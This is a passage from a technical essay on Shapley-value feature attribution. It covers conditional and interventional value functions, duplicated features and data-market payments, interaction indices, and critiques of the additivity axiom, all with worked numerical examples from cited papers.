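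For the second, they took real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40, because a dropped gene could still get credit through its correlation with a chosen one. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer this ranking. But replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, improved the interventional ranking too.

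This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but all three models in these experiments were linear, and linear models extrapolate predictably. For a forest or a neural network, an attribution that is true to the model also reflects its behaviour on impossible records, which people rarely want to know about.

### Compromises and their limits

Several later methods try to avoid the choice by adding causal knowledge. Frye and two colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the small example, this means choosing one of Rozenfeld's two cases instead of averaging them, so the scores are either 1 and 0 or 0.2 and 0.8. The method gives up the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. Causal Shapley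 values and Shapley Flow, which credits the links between features, also need at least part of a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. Work on such methods continues, for example in *cc-Shapley* (2026), but Chen and colleagues note in their survey that nobody knows the graph in the vast majority of applications.

Another approach keeps the interventional average but restricts it to records that lie on the data manifold. Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers who proposed it, had earlier joined Janzing in arguing for the interventional choice. The restriction avoids the worst extrapolation, but the three properties still conflict. When $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the only realistic record with $x_2 = 1$ is (1, 1), so $v(\{2\}) = 1$ and the unused feature gets half of the credit again. With weaker correlations, the scores depend on how unusual a record has to be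 before the method excludes it.

These methods also require a lot of computation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal and on-manifold variants out of their comparison because these variants require generative models or assumptions that are often incompatible with production systems that must respond within milliseconds.

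## A feature entered twice

A dataset may contain the same feature twice, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Under the conditional value function, the two copies get equal scores, but their combined score can be larger or smaller than the feature's score before it was duplicated. The scores of other features then change to compensate, even though the copy adds no information and every prediction stays the same.

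### How a copy changes the other scores

Kumar and colleagues show this with a model $f$ that has three inputs, A, B and C, where C always equals B. They compare it with a model $f'$ that takes only A and B and uses B's value for both B and C, so $f'(x_A, x_B) = f(x_A, x_B, x_B)$. The two models give the same prediction for every real record.

Anyone who knows B also knows C, and the reverse. The conditional value function therefore gives

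$$v(B) = v(C) = v(BC), \qquad v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC).$$

Take $v(\emptyset)$ to be 0. With two players, A comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its score is

$$\phi'_A = \tfrac12\, v(A) + \tfrac12\,[v(AB) - v(B)].$$

With three players, A comes first in only two of the six orders. In the other four, at least one copy is already there, and a second copy makes no difference:

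$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\, v(A) + \tfrac23\,[v(AB) - v(B)].$$

B now adds nothing in the three orders where C comes before it. It comes first in two orders, and in one it comes after A but before C, so

$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13\, v(B) + \tfrac16\,[v(AB) - v(A)].$$

Subtracting A's old score from its new one gives

$$\phi_A - \phi'_A = \tfrac16\,[v(AB) - v(A) - v(B)].$$

The bracket is what A and B achieve together beyond the sum of what they achieve separately. By efficiency, the combined score of B and C changes by as much as A's score does, in the opposite direction. If the bracket is zero, A keeps its score and B and C split B's old score equally, which can still change the ranking. For example, if A scores 3 and B scores 4, adding C leaves A with 3 and gives B and C 2 each, so A moves into first place.

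### When copying shrinks or inflates the total

In one game, AND, the result is 1 if both A and B are known and 0 otherwise. A model that multiplies two independent features, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, gives this game for the record (1, 1). In another game, OR, the result is 1 if A, B or both are known and 0 otherwise. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example is the same game with a result of 1/4 instead of 1.

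| Game | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, no copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| AND, with copy | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| OR, no copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| OR, with copy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the AND game, the credit goes to whichever feature completes the pair. A now comes first in only a third of the orders and completes the pair in the rest, so it gets 2/3 of the credit. In the OR game, the first feature to arrive gets all the credit, so A's share is only 1/3 because two of the three features are now versions of B. More copies strengthen the effect. With nine versions of B, A gets 0.9 in the AND game and 0.1 in the OR game.

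Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. Suppose B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that always matches it. Two auditors could examine effectively the same function and report different scores for B, because only one of them counted C as a player.

The interventional value function avoids this if the model ignores C, because the other scores then don't change. But which of two copies a trained model uses may be an accident of training. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, trained a neural network to predict income from census data in which marital status and "relationship", a feature with values such as "husband", are near-copies. Averaged over the data, the interventional scores showed that the network relied more on marital status. The conditional scores of the two features were equal because the features are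 so strongly correlated.

### Splitting the credit or leaving a feature out

The best argument for Shapley credit here is that a simpler method, leave-one-out, does much worse. It scores a feature by how much the result falls without it. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes two sellers who offer identical features. Removing either feature changes nothing, so both score zero, even if they are very useful for prediction. Shapley's rule gives each half the credit. In the OR game with a copy, leave-one-out gives all three features zero, so someone could conclude that none of them matters.

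Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt that splitting the credit solves the problem. They study importance across a whole population, where the total to be shared is the variance that a regression explains. Their version of leave-one-out, called LOCO, is the loss in predictive accuracy from dropping a feature. The Shapley value in this setting is a weighted average of LOCO scores over models with fewer features. They consider the outcome

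$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \text{noise},$$

where $X_1$ has variance 1, and ask what happens when all $d$ features are identical.

Suppose first that $\beta = 0$, so $X_1$ has no role in producing the outcome. The features together explain a variance of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$, and each gets an equal share. With ten features and $\gamma = 1$, the total is 81 and $X_1$ scores 8.1, the same as each of the nine features that do produce the outcome. If instead $\gamma = 0$ and only $X_1$ matters, it scores $\beta^2/d$, a tenth of what it would get if the features were independent. LOCO is zero in both cases. (Verdinelli and Wasserman print $\gamma^2 d^2$ as the score of $X_1$ in the case where $\beta = 0$. That can't be right under their own definition, because it is more than the features explain together.)

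This objection depends on knowing how the outcome arises, which we cannot learn from observation alone when the features are identical. An experiment that changed $X_1$ alone might find no effect, in which case a score of 8.1 would be badly misleading about causes. But $X_1$ is exactly as useful as the other features for predicting $Y$.

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a modified LOCO, which divides the LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient. For a feature with an exact copy, it is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero. They acknowledge that no measure is perfect and call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain", since it removes one distortion but introduces other kinds of bias.

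### Rankings under partial correlation

Strong correlation can distort rankings even when no feature is an exact copy of another. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, count a feature as more influential if knowing it alone brings the expected prediction closer to the actual one. They tested conditional Shapley scores against this standard in linear models with two normally distributed features. In every case, the less influential feature had the larger score for some records, and this happened for more records when the correlation was 0.6 than when it was 0.2.

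One of their models, $0.5x_1 + x_2$, shows how this happens. For the record (2, 0), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. With a correlation of 0.2, knowing only $x_1$ gives an expected prediction of 1.4, while knowing only $x_2$ gives 0. The first is closer to the actual prediction, so $x_1$ counts as more influential, and it also has the larger Shapley score. With a correlation of 0.6, knowing only $x_1$ gives 2.2, an error of 1.2. Knowing only $x_2$ still gives 0, an error of 1, so $x_2$ now counts as more influential. But $x_1$ still has the larger Shapley score, 1.6 compared with $-0.6$ for $x_2$.

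The Shapley ranking may not be the one at fault. Learning that $x_2$ is 0 leaves the expected prediction at the average, so it doesn't help on its own. It comes out ahead only because learning $x_1$ overshoots the prediction. Still, Kwon and Zou's standard makes sense for someone who wants a short list of features that reproduces the prediction. For this, they propose WeightedSHAP, which learns from the data how much weight to give to contributions to small and large coalitions. It requires choosing a measure of success to optimise, and the scores no longer have to add up to the prediction minus the average.

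### Players who split, merge or copy themselves

Game theorists have long known that players can change their combined share by splitting or merging. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) give an example in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* with three voters who have two votes each. If a decision needs all six votes, each voter has a Shapley value of 1/3. If one of them splits into two voters with one vote each, all four voters are needed and each gets 1/4, which raises the split voter's total to 1/2. If a decision needs only five votes, the same split lowers the total to 1/6. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a voter's total, but the possible loss grows with the number of voters.

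Splitting a voter differs from copying a feature because both halves of the voter are needed when a decision takes all six votes. In the AND game, either copy of B is enough, and the copies' total credit falls. Recording a location as latitude and longitude is more like splitting a voter, while recording a temperature in two units is copying. Merging can also reduce the players' total. In *Collusion Properties of Values*, Haller (1994) found some weighted voting games in which two players lose combined power by making a proxy agreement.

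A different rule would avoid these problems if it satisfied collusion neutrality, which requires that two players who act as one receive the same total as before. van den Brink (2009), in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*, proves that no rule can satisfy it together with efficiency and the null player axiom. The best-known neutral rule, the Banzhaf value, gives every coalition the same weight when averaging a player's marginal contributions, but it isn't efficient.

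In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study copying in games with diminishing returns, where a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. They prove that under Shapley's rule, a player never loses by making copies, and that the player's total rises towards what the player would achieve alone. With two copies, one is likely to arrive early, when there is more to add. In a three-player game, a player's average contributions to coalitions of zero, one and two others each have a weight of 1/3. After that player makes a copy, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In one of their examples, the average contributions are 3, 2 and 1, and copying raises the player's total from 2 to 7/3. The same shift towards early arrival explains the loss in the AND game, where B adds nothing if it arrives before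 A.

Han and colleagues also show that under the Banzhaf value, a single copy leaves the copying player's total unchanged, and further copies reduce it towards zero. But copying can still change other players' values. In the AND game, adding C leaves the total for B and C at 1/2 but raises A's Banzhaf value from 1/2 to 3/4. In the OR game, adding C lowers A's value from 1/2 to 1/4.

### Data markets

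Copying matters most when the scores determine payments. In Agarwal and colleagues' proposed market, sellers supply features, a buyer pays for the resulting gain in accuracy, and the market divides the money among the sellers. Under Shapley's rule, two sellers with identical features get half each. If one of them submits the feature again under another name, that seller's share rises to two-thirds and the other's falls to one-third.

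*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with training data instead of features. An honest party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and a copying party had images of 2 and 8. They pooled their data to train a model to recognise all three digits, and the value function was the model's accuracy. The copying party's combined Shapley value rose with each extra copy of its dataset, while the honest party's fell.

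Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out all the money and make copying unprofitable. The OR game shows why. Once the copy is added, A, B and C are interchangeable and $v$ doesn't indicate which is the copy, so any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must give each of them 1/3.

Their solution is to pay out less than the full amount. The market multiplies each feature's Shapley value by a penalty that shrinks exponentially as the feature becomes more similar to the others. With one choice of penalty strength, the two identical sellers start with about 0.18 each, and the one who makes a copy drops to about 0.09. This removes the incentive to copy, but even before any copying, the two sellers together receive only about 37% of the money. After the copying, the honest seller is left with about 0.05, a larger loss than the copying seller's.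 The market also needs a measure of similarity, and it penalises honest sellers whose data happen to be alike.

*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) traces the incentive to submit copies to the conditional value function, under which a copy earns credit through its correlation with the outcome. It proposes using the interventional function instead, which removes this incentive. This requires knowing how the model uses its inputs and accepting payments that depend partly on the model's output for unrealistic records.

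### What grouping and causal order require

Since $v$ doesn't show whether a feature is a copy or an independent feature that happens to be just as informative, a repair that keeps efficiency needs other information. The simplest is a list of which features belong together. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, uses this list to average only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. With B and C in one group, the possible orders are ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. In both the AND game and the OR game, B and C get 1/4 each and A gets 1/2, the same as it would without the copy.

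Grouping features works well for exact copies, which are easy to find. It is harder to justify when features overlap only partly, because someone has to decide how much overlap makes a group, and the scores depend on that decision. For example, if an analyst grouped A and B in the OR game and left C alone, C would get 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. An analyst can also report a single score for the group, which avoids dividing credit among its members but doesn't show which of them the model uses.

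Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge instead. If B causes C, B always comes before C, so C gets no credit if it is an exact copy of B. Kumar and colleagues write that the other features then keep the scores they had without the copy, but this depends on how one weights the remaining orders. With the usual equal weights on ABC, BAC and BCA, A still gets 2/3 in the AND game and 1/3 in the OR game, as it did under the ordinary Shapley value. The copy affects A's score because it changes how often A comes first.

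The two ways to remove this effect are to require C to come immediately after B, which is grouping again, and to specify a complete causal order, such as A, then B, then C. With a complete order, adding C at the end changes nothing, but B gets all the credit in the AND game and A gets all of it in the OR game, with or without the copy.

In their census example, Frye and colleagues needed only a rough ordering, which put age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley score but the largest asymmetric one, because it carries information about several later features. This result is useful if the ordering is right. But when a temperature is entered in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, neither number causes the other, so causal knowledge gives no reason to put one first.

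### Choosing which features to keep

Shapley scores are an unreliable guide to which features to keep in a model when some features are copies of others. Suppose the information in B raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, the information in A raises it by 4, and both together raise it by 14. If C is a copy of B, then B and C score 5 each and A scores 4. Keeping the two highest-scoring features, B and C, would raise accuracy by 10 points, while keeping A and B would raise it by 14.

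A cutoff can fail in the opposite way. If B's information is worth 6 points and the data contain three copies of it, each copy scores 2. Dropping every feature that scores below 3 would remove all three copies and lose the 6 points. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero, so removing every zero-scoring feature at once causes the same loss. Removing one feature at a time and recalculating the scores avoids this, because the last copy's score rises to 6 once the other two are gone.

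Frye and colleagues suggest using asymmetric scores to support feature selection without retraining the model. If the candidate features come first in every order, their scores sum to an estimate of the accuracy achievable with those features alone. This avoids the problem with copies, but only because the sum is the value of that coalition minus the value of using no features. Choosing between sets of features depends on what each set achieves, not on how credit is divided within it.

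## Features that matter only in combination

Shapley scores can hide how a model works even when its features are independent, so that no feature duplicates another and the conditional and interventional value functions agree. When several features affect the output jointly, the Shapley rule divides the joint effect equally among them and adds each share to the effect that feature has on its own. Each feature's score therefore doesn't show how much comes from the feature alone and how much from joint effects.

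### Three models with equal scores

Consider a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1x_2$, each with a mean of 0. If we know only $x_1$, the expected output is $x_1$ times the mean of $x_2$, which is 0. Knowing only $x_2$ also gives 0. The expected output changes only when we know both features, so each gets half the credit. For the input $x_1 = 10$, $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and both features score 0.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that in a product of $d$ such features, each one scores $f(x)/d$, even if one value is far larger than the others.

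These equal scores are reasonable for describing what happens when either feature is reset to 0, which removes the whole output, or raised by 1%, which raises the output by 1%. But they don't reflect the effect of adding the same amount to each feature. Adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the output from 1 to 1.1, while adding 1 to $x_2$ raises it to 11. Anyone who took equal scores to mean equal sensitivity to such changes would be wrong by a factor of 100.

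*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) considers the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the record (1, 1, 1), again with independent features that have a mean of 0. The output is 3. $x_1$ always adds 1, while $x_2$ adds 0 if it is included before $x_3$ and 2 if it is included after, for an average of 1. The same holds for $x_3$, so all three features score 1. The additive model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ has the same output and scores at this record, but in the first model a small change to $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of the same change to $x_1$.

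Sivill and Flach (2023) also use this example in *Shapley Sets*. They accept equal scores as a way to divide the change in the prediction, but not as a description of the model's behaviour. No efficient rule could do both here. Resetting $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ to its mean lowers the output by 1, 2 or 2 respectively. These drops add up to 5, but an efficient rule's scores must add up to the change in the prediction, which is 3.

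The extreme case is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If each bit is a fair coin toss, the expected output is 1/2 whether we know one bit or neither. At (1, 0) the output is 1, so each bit gets a Shapley score of 1/4. The additive model $(x_1 + 1 - x_2)/2$ gives the same output and scores for this record. But flipping one bit lowers the additive model's output to 1/2 and the output of exclusive-or to 0.

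### How the rule divides a joint effect

All three results follow from splitting the output into pieces, one for each set of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The piece for the empty set is the average prediction. A piece for one feature is that feature's main effect, and a piece for two or more is an interaction. Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA decomposition. For a single record, the main effects and interactions are the weights $a_R$ from the uniqueness proof, so the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

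| Model and record | Main effects | Interaction | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ at (10, 0.1) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 2, for $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1, 1, 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 |
| Exclusive-or at (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $(x_1 + 1 - x_2)/2$ at (1, 0) | 1/4, 1/4 | none | 1/4, 1/4 |

How much of an output counts as interaction depends on the background data as well as the model. If the two features in the product had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the record (10, 0.1) would have main effects of 9 and $-0.9$ and an interaction of $-8.1$. The scores would be 4.95 and $-4.95$ instead of 0.5 and 0.5, even though the formula and output are the same.

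Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the models in that class have no interactions. SHAP scores for many records still contain some clues about interactions. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the score of $x_2$ is $x_2x_3$, so records with the same $x_2$ can have different scores when $x_3$ differs. A plot of the scores of $x_2$ against its values would therefore show scatter, which suggests that $x_2$ interacts with another feature. Enouen and Liu saw this pattern in SHAP scores for bicycle hire data, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, but it was mixed with the effects of other features.

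### Contributions that cancel

The contributions that go into a score can have opposite signs. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues describe a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the hour and the light level. For one record, the expected probability of occupancy is 0.24 if we know neither feature, 0.25 if we know only the hour, 0.40 if we know only the light level, and 0.01 if we know both. The light level therefore adds 0.16 if it comes first and subtracts 0.24 if it comes second. Its score is the average of these contributions, $-0.04$, which looks negligible.

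A feature can also score 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel. *Shapley Residuals* describes a hypothetical university that computes $g + d - 2gd$ and admits anyone with a positive result, where $g$ is $-1$ for men and 1 for women, and $d$ is 1 for one department and $-1$ for the other. If both features have a mean of 0, a woman applying to the department with $d = 1$ has main effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of $-2$. Both features score 0, although a man applying there would be admitted. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes a game in which $x_1$ alone achieves 1, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together achieve 1, and every other coalition achieves 0. All three players have a Shapley value of 0.

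*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) traces the problem to the local value function. Adding a feature can raise or lower this function, so a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel. Shapley effects, the global scores that divide up variance, avoid this cancellation because knowing one more feature can't reduce explained variance.

They also show the opposite error, in which a feature gets credit for a formula that the model didn't use. Their model uses either a linear formula in $x_1$ and $x_2$ or one in $x_3$ and $x_4$, depending on the sign of $x_6$. Even when $x_6$ selects the first formula, $x_3$ and $x_4$ generally get non-zero scores.

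The decomposition shows why. Suppose $x_6$ selects each formula half the time, and $x_3$ would contribute 4 more than its average under the second formula. The main effect of $x_3$ is then 2. When $x_6$ selects the first formula, the interaction between $x_3$ and $x_6$ is $-2$, which cancels that main effect in the output. But Shapley credit splits the interaction equally between the two features, so $x_3$ scores $2 - 1 = 1$.

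Amoukou and Brunel's remedy, R-LOCO, groups records for which leaving out each feature harms the prediction to a similar extent. It then gives each record the average loss in its group. In the switching model, this can separate records to which the model applies different formulas. However, the scores no longer add up to the prediction, and the method requires training a separate model without each feature and choosing how to group the records.

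### Synergy and redundancy

Features can interact because they contribute more together than separately, as in exclusive-or, or because they overlap, as two copies do. Enouen and Liu distinguish these cases by how the interaction's piece $f_S$ varies with the output over the whole population. They call the interaction synergy if $f_S$ varies and tends to rise and fall with the output, and redundancy if it tends to move against the output. When features are independent, the covariance of $f_S$ with the output equals the variance of $f_S$, so every interaction is synergistic.

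Redundancy requires correlated features. In the earlier example $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, the conditional value function gives main effects of $x_1$ and $0.8x_2$. These count some of the same information twice, and the interaction of $-0.8x_2$ corrects for it. At (1, 1), splitting the interaction equally subtracts 0.4 from each main effect, which leaves scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Shapley values split an interaction equally whether it comes from overlapping information or from a combined effect, so the final scores don't show which of the two occurred.

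The sign of an interaction for a single record cannot safely replace this test. In exclusive-or, neither bit is ever redundant, yet their interaction is $+1/2$ at (1, 0) and $-1/2$ at (1, 1). *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which computes interaction scores, gives the usual reading that a positive score indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy, which would be wrong at (1, 1).

Enouen and Liu propose checking whether interactions matter by training a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, and comparing it with the original model. On the bicycle data, a neural network had a normalised squared error of 6.59% and the GAM had 17.4%. Adding a few low-order interactions to the GAM reduced its error to 6.23%. On photographs of 200 bird species, a network identified 65.0% correctly, compared with 33.2% for an additive model that treated each patch of the image separately.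 Allowing interactions within blocks of three by three patches raised the additive model's accuracy only to 46.8%.

A large gap is good evidence that the model relies on interactions, though Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive design might narrow the gap for images. When features are correlated, a small gap is less reassuring. For example, a GAM would fit $f = x_1$ perfectly, but the conditional scores give 0.4 to the unused feature.

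### Is the additivity axiom to blame?

Some critics blame the additivity axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient". But people who play two games at once may behave in ways that neither game would lead to separately, so it is unclear why their shares should add up. Kumar and colleagues add that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning for a model that is not a sum.

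Kumar and colleagues test what the additivity axiom contributes by dropping it and considering another rule that satisfies the remaining axioms. This rule gives every null feature zero and divides the total equally among the others. In the heating example, floor area and insulation would get 90 each instead of 240 and $-60$, which is useless as an account of a linear model. They conclude that additivity is needed for linear models, but that Shapley scores are as uninformative for non-additive models as this alternative is for linear ones.

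The comparison is fair for pure interactions, but additivity doesn't make the scores uninformative. The alternative rule gives the same scores as the Shapley value in all three opening examples. In the product and in exclusive-or, neither feature has any effect alone, so symmetry and efficiency already require an equal split. Additivity only keeps main effects separate from interactions before the division, which makes the scores more informative.

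Defenders of the rule can also derive it without additivity. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982) gives a proof, published in a journal in 1985, that replaces additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. Under this condition, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency, a player's share can't fall if none of the player's marginal contributions falls. Strong monotonicity implies marginality.

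The proof simplifies the game until symmetry determines the answer. In a game where every coalition has value 0, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0, so in any game, a player who adds nothing to any coalition must also get 0. Any other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. Removing a term that doesn't involve a given player leaves that player's marginal contributions unchanged, so the player's share does not change either. This settles the shares of everyone who is missing from at least one term. The players who appear in every term are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

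Additivity then follows without being assumed. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) takes another route, replacing additivity with the requirement that groups of players can't profit from certain manipulations. That requirement is sensible when the players are people, but features have no incentive to manipulate the result.

Neither derivation makes the scores more useful for a model with interactions, because both lead to the same scores. Monotonicity doesn't determine how the credit for $x_2$ should compare between $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, because $x_2$ always adds 1 in the first model and adds 0 or 2 in the second, so neither set of contributions is uniformly larger. Sundararajan and Najmi state a version of monotonicity for models, which compares slopes instead, but it doesn't apply here either, because the slope in $x_2$ is 1 in the first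 model and $2x_3$ in the second.

Lundberg and Lee claimed in SHAP's founding paper that their other properties made symmetry redundant, but van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. A rule that always credits features in one fixed order also shows that symmetry is needed. It is efficient and strongly monotonic, but in the product it gives the whole output to whichever feature comes last. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also leaves out symmetry when it states that completeness and strong monotonicity together uniquely determine SHAP. Users of SHAP therefore have to accept the equal division of interactions as a separate assumption, which nothing about the model itself supports.

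### Interaction scores

The most direct repair is to report scores for groups of features as well as for single ones. The standard score for a pair comes from Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, who defined it in 1999:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket measures how much more $i$ and $j$ add to $S$ together than separately. The weights average this difference over all orders in which the pair arrives as if it were one player. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores 2 and the other pairs score 0, which shows the interaction that was not visible in the individual scores.

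But these pair scores and the ordinary Shapley values add up to 5 in this example, when the output is only 3. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) names three main interaction indices, all of which restore the correct total. When they report only single features and pairs, they work as follows:

- n-Shapley values keep the pair scores above and subtract half of each one from the Shapley value of each member. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) presents them as a more expressive alternative to individual scores.
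- The Shapley-Taylor index gives each single feature $v(\{i\})$, its value alone. For a pair, it averages the bracket over all orders of the individual features, taking $S$ to be the features that arrive before both members of the pair.
- Faith-Shap looks for the scores that best reproduce the whole game. *TT-FSI* (2026) defines them as the solution of a weighted regression:

$$\min_I \sum_{T \subseteq N} w_T \Bigl(v(T) - \sum_{S \subseteq T,\ |S| \le 2} I_S\Bigr)^2$$

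This is KernelSHAP's regression, with the same weights $w_T$, extended from single features to pairs.

In a model with no interactions among three or more features, the three indices agree. For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, they all give 1 to $x_1$, 2 to the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$, and 0 to everything else. They differ when the model has larger interactions than the ones they report, because each has its own way of distributing the excess. The product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ of four independent features with a mean of 0 shows this clearly. At (1, 1, 1, 1), its output of 1 comes entirely from a four-way interaction:

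| Index | Each of 4 features | Each of 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | $-1/4$ | $1/3$ | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | $1/6$ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | $-1/5$ | $3/10$ | 1 |

The model contains no pairwise interactions and no main effects, yet every index assigns pairwise interactions, and two assign negative effects to single features. Uniqueness theorems don't resolve the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that one set of axioms, which extends Shapley's, singles out the Shapley-Taylor index, while *TT-FSI* says that a different axiom, faithfulness, singles out Faith-Shap. Someone who wants a good approximation to the whole game has a reason to prefer Faith-Shap, but Shapley-Taylor may be preferable if a single feature's score should equal its value on its own.

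Scoring larger groups of features moves the problem to interactions among even more features. Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap scores for groups of up to $k$ features can settle every hypothesis only if the models have no interactions among more than $k$ features. The reader also has many more scores to interpret. Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a long prompt to a language model can have far more.

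### Warnings, groups and transformed payoffs

Shapley residuals keep the ordinary Shapley values and add a measure of what those values leave out. The calculation for each feature keeps its marginal contribution to every coalition and sets the contributions of all other features to zero. Least squares then finds the game whose marginal contributions are closest to these, and the match is exact only if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. The value of the full coalition in that game is the feature's Shapley value, and the residual is the part of the contributions that the game does not reproduce.

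In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the residual is zero for $x_1$ and non-zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$. It is zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a group, which shows that they interact only with each other. In the office example, many light levels with scores near zero had large residuals, so a low score alone did not mean that light was unimportant. However, computing residuals requires the value of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. *Shapley Residuals* also acknowledges that practitioners may find the residuals hard to interpret, and calls for studies of whether they help people make better decisions.

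Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, finds groups of features that interact with one another but not with anything outside the group, and gives each group a single score instead of dividing the interaction among its features. In the same example, $x_1$ gets 1 and the group of $x_2$ and $x_3$ gets 2. These are the ordinary Shapley values of a game in which each group is one player. To find the groups, the method checks whether the joint value of two sets of features differs from the sum of their separate values by more than a threshold. If it does, the method repeatedly halves one set to locate the interacting features. The number of checks grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

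Grouping interacting features avoids an arbitrary split, but it may explain very little. If $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$ and $x_2$ interacts with $x_3$, all three belong to one group even if $x_1$ and $x_3$ never interact. A neural network in which every feature interacts with some other could have a single group that gets all the credit. The groups also depend on the threshold for counting an interaction. In $100x_1 + 100x_2 + 0.01x_1x_2$, a very low threshold would merge two features that act almost independently.

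She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, instead changes the scale on which contributions add up. The method is for global importance, where the payoff measures how well a model performs with each subset of features. It learns an increasing function $T$ and scores $\beta_j$ such that, as nearly as possible,

$$T(v(S)) = \sum_{j \in S} T(\beta_j)$$

Suppose two features achieve 3 and 4 alone and 5 together. Their Shapley values are 2 and 3. If $T$ squares its input, the features can keep scores of 3 and 4, because $9 + 16 = 25$. The scores no longer add up to 5, but their squares add up to $5^2$. Raising the payoffs to a very high power approximates a winner-takes-all game, in which a coalition achieves only as much as its best member.

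A transformation of this kind can remove interactions that come from the choice of scale, but not those in the product or exclusive-or. In both cases, each feature alone gives no gain over the average prediction. Since $T(0) = 0$, the right-hand side of the equation is 0 for each feature alone, and therefore also for both together. But the two features together give a positive gain, and because $T$ is increasing, it cannot map a positive gain to 0.

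## A decision tree whose only relevant feature scores zero

When positive and negative contributions cancel, the only feature needed to guarantee a prediction can score zero, while a feature that makes no difference to the guarantee gets all the credit. Since 2023, a small group of researchers who study explanation with formal logic have constructed many such examples. They conclude that the usual SHAP scores are unfit for explaining predictions, and propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function.

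### The tree

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the simplest example, a regression tree with two features, each either 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is $-\tfrac12$ when $x_2 = 0$ and $\tfrac32$ when $x_2 = 1$. The record to explain is (1, 1), so the output is 1. All four combinations of values are equally likely, so the features are independent and the conditional and interventional value functions agree.

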